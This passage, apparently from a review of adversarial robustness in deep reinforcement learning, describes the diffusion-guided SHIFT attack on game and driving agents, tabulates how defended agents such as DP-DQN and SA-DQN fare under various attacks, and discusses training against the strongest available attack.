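All the attacks so far leave the scene recognisable to a person, but SHIFT, introduced by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, changes the scene itself. It uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. They trained the model on ordinary play to generate the next frame from the previous four frames and actions. During an attack, the gradient of $Q(s,\pi(\tilde x))$ steers each step towards a picture $\tilde x$ that makes the agent choose a bad action for the true state. A second network, trained to reconstruct normal frames, steers the result away from unrealistic pictures.

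SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O starts from the true history and changes details, for example by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. SHIFT-I continues from the frames the agent has already seen, so it can build an entire false sequence in which the car has already passed the crossing. The attacker needs the policy, knowledge of its defences and the true state at every step.

Removing a small object illustrates why norm limits miss such changes. If the object covers ten pixels that each differ from the background by 0.5, removing it gives an $\ell_2$ length of only 1.6. The same removal exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 15/255 by a factor of more than eight. Changing every pixel of an 84×84 frame by 15/255 stays within that limit and leaves the object in place, but gives an $\ell_2$ length of 4.9.

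The next table shows DP-DQN's average return over ten runs of Freeway. This agent combines a cautious policy with a diffusion model that cleans up its observations.

| Attack | Return | Frames with a changed action |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% |
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% |
| Rotation by one degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| Small sideways or vertical shift | 26.8 | 22.1% |
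| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

DP-DQN's resistance to PGD and PA-AD carried over fairly well to small rotations and shifts, but not to the SHIFT attack. Rotation changed more of the agent's actions than SHIFT-O did but harmed the agent less, because SHIFT-O targets low-value actions.

In Pong, SA-DQN scored −21.0 under SHIFT-O and still only −20.8 when Sun and colleagues limited the attack to a quarter of the frames. In Freeway, it scored 19.4 under SHIFT-O on every frame, compared with 1.2 for an undefended DQN. The published table gives clean scores only for the undefended agent, so it is uncertain how much each defended agent lost.

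If the picture shows an empty crossing, even a perfect policy would drive on, so a smoother policy can't solve this problem. To detect the inconsistency, the agent needs information from another source, such as a second sensor or a memory of the pedestrian being there a moment ago. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that SHIFT-O can leave such inconsistencies, and that a single true frame could expose SHIFT-I.

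### Which combinations have results

The table below shows results for each training method against each kind of attack. "Untested" means that the studies discussed so far report no result for that combination, though other studies may have measured it. Percentages are shares of the return without an attack.

| Training | Random noise | One-step attack | Multi-step search | Planning attack | Larger budget | Another norm | Changed scene |
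|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise re-training (Kos and Song) | Played well | Improved | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| FGSM re-training (Kos and Song) | Untested | Improved | Untested | Untested | Held up at 5 times, under FGSM | Untested | Untested |
| RS-DQN (Fischer and colleagues) | Untested | Kept most | Kept most, with short steps | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
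| DQN, half of frames attacked (Zhang and colleagues) | Untested | Untested | Lost nearly all | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| ATPA (Wang) | Kept all | Untested | 94–99% | Untested | Curves only; best of four methods | Untested | Untested |
| SA-DQN, convex relaxation (Zhang and colleagues) | Certified in Pong and Freeway | Kept all in Pong and Freeway | 99% or more | Kept nearly all | Lost Pong at 5 times; 70% in Freeway at 13 times | Untested | Lost Pong |
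| SA-PPO (Zhang and colleagues) | Kept most | Untested | 30–90% | Below 0 to 69% | Untested | Untested | Untested |

The two SA-DQN results outside the training budget come from agents that other groups downloaded or trained, so those agents may differ from the certified ones. The column for another norm is empty because none of these studies trained an agent under one norm and attacked it under another. The evidence on robustness across norms comes from image classifiers. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work from 2021 to 2025, also lists generalisation among the field's open problems.

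### Training on the strongest available attack

Training against a weak attack risks making the agent robust only to that attack, as in catastrophic overfitting. A stronger attack comes closer to the true inner minimum, and results from Wang's agents suggest that training against it also protects against attacks with other objectives within the same perturbation set. Certified training goes further, because a certificate covers every attack within the budget.

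The objection is that the agent learns to withstand one set of perturbations and little else. SA-DQN's collapse in Pong at a perturbation size of 0.02, the HalfCheetah agents that specialised in one magnitude, and the MNIST networks all support this. Even within one set, an agent can specialise in resisting a particular attacker. The ATLA agent on Ant withstood the adversary it was trained against but not PA-AD.

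Most of this evidence shows that the training fails to protect agents beyond a certain range of attacks, not that it makes them more vulnerable to those attacks. In Pong, SA-DQN did about as badly as an undefended agent at the larger attack budgets of 0.02 and 0.05. In Freeway, it did much better than an undefended agent at these budgets and under SHIFT. The training may have made the agent more vulnerable in the driving simulator AirSim, where SA-DQN scored 5.4 under SHIFT-O and the undefended DQN scored 9.8, but the comparison is hard to interpret without the defended agent's score without an attack.

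How hard to search for an attack and which set of perturbations to search are therefore separate decisions. Within a chosen set, the evidence supports training on the strongest attack that the agent can still learn from. If the attacker's budget is uncertain, the HalfCheetah results support varying the magnitude during training over fixing it at the largest plausible value. Enlarging the set to cover every norm and budget would not work, because it would soon include perturbations that erase the ball.
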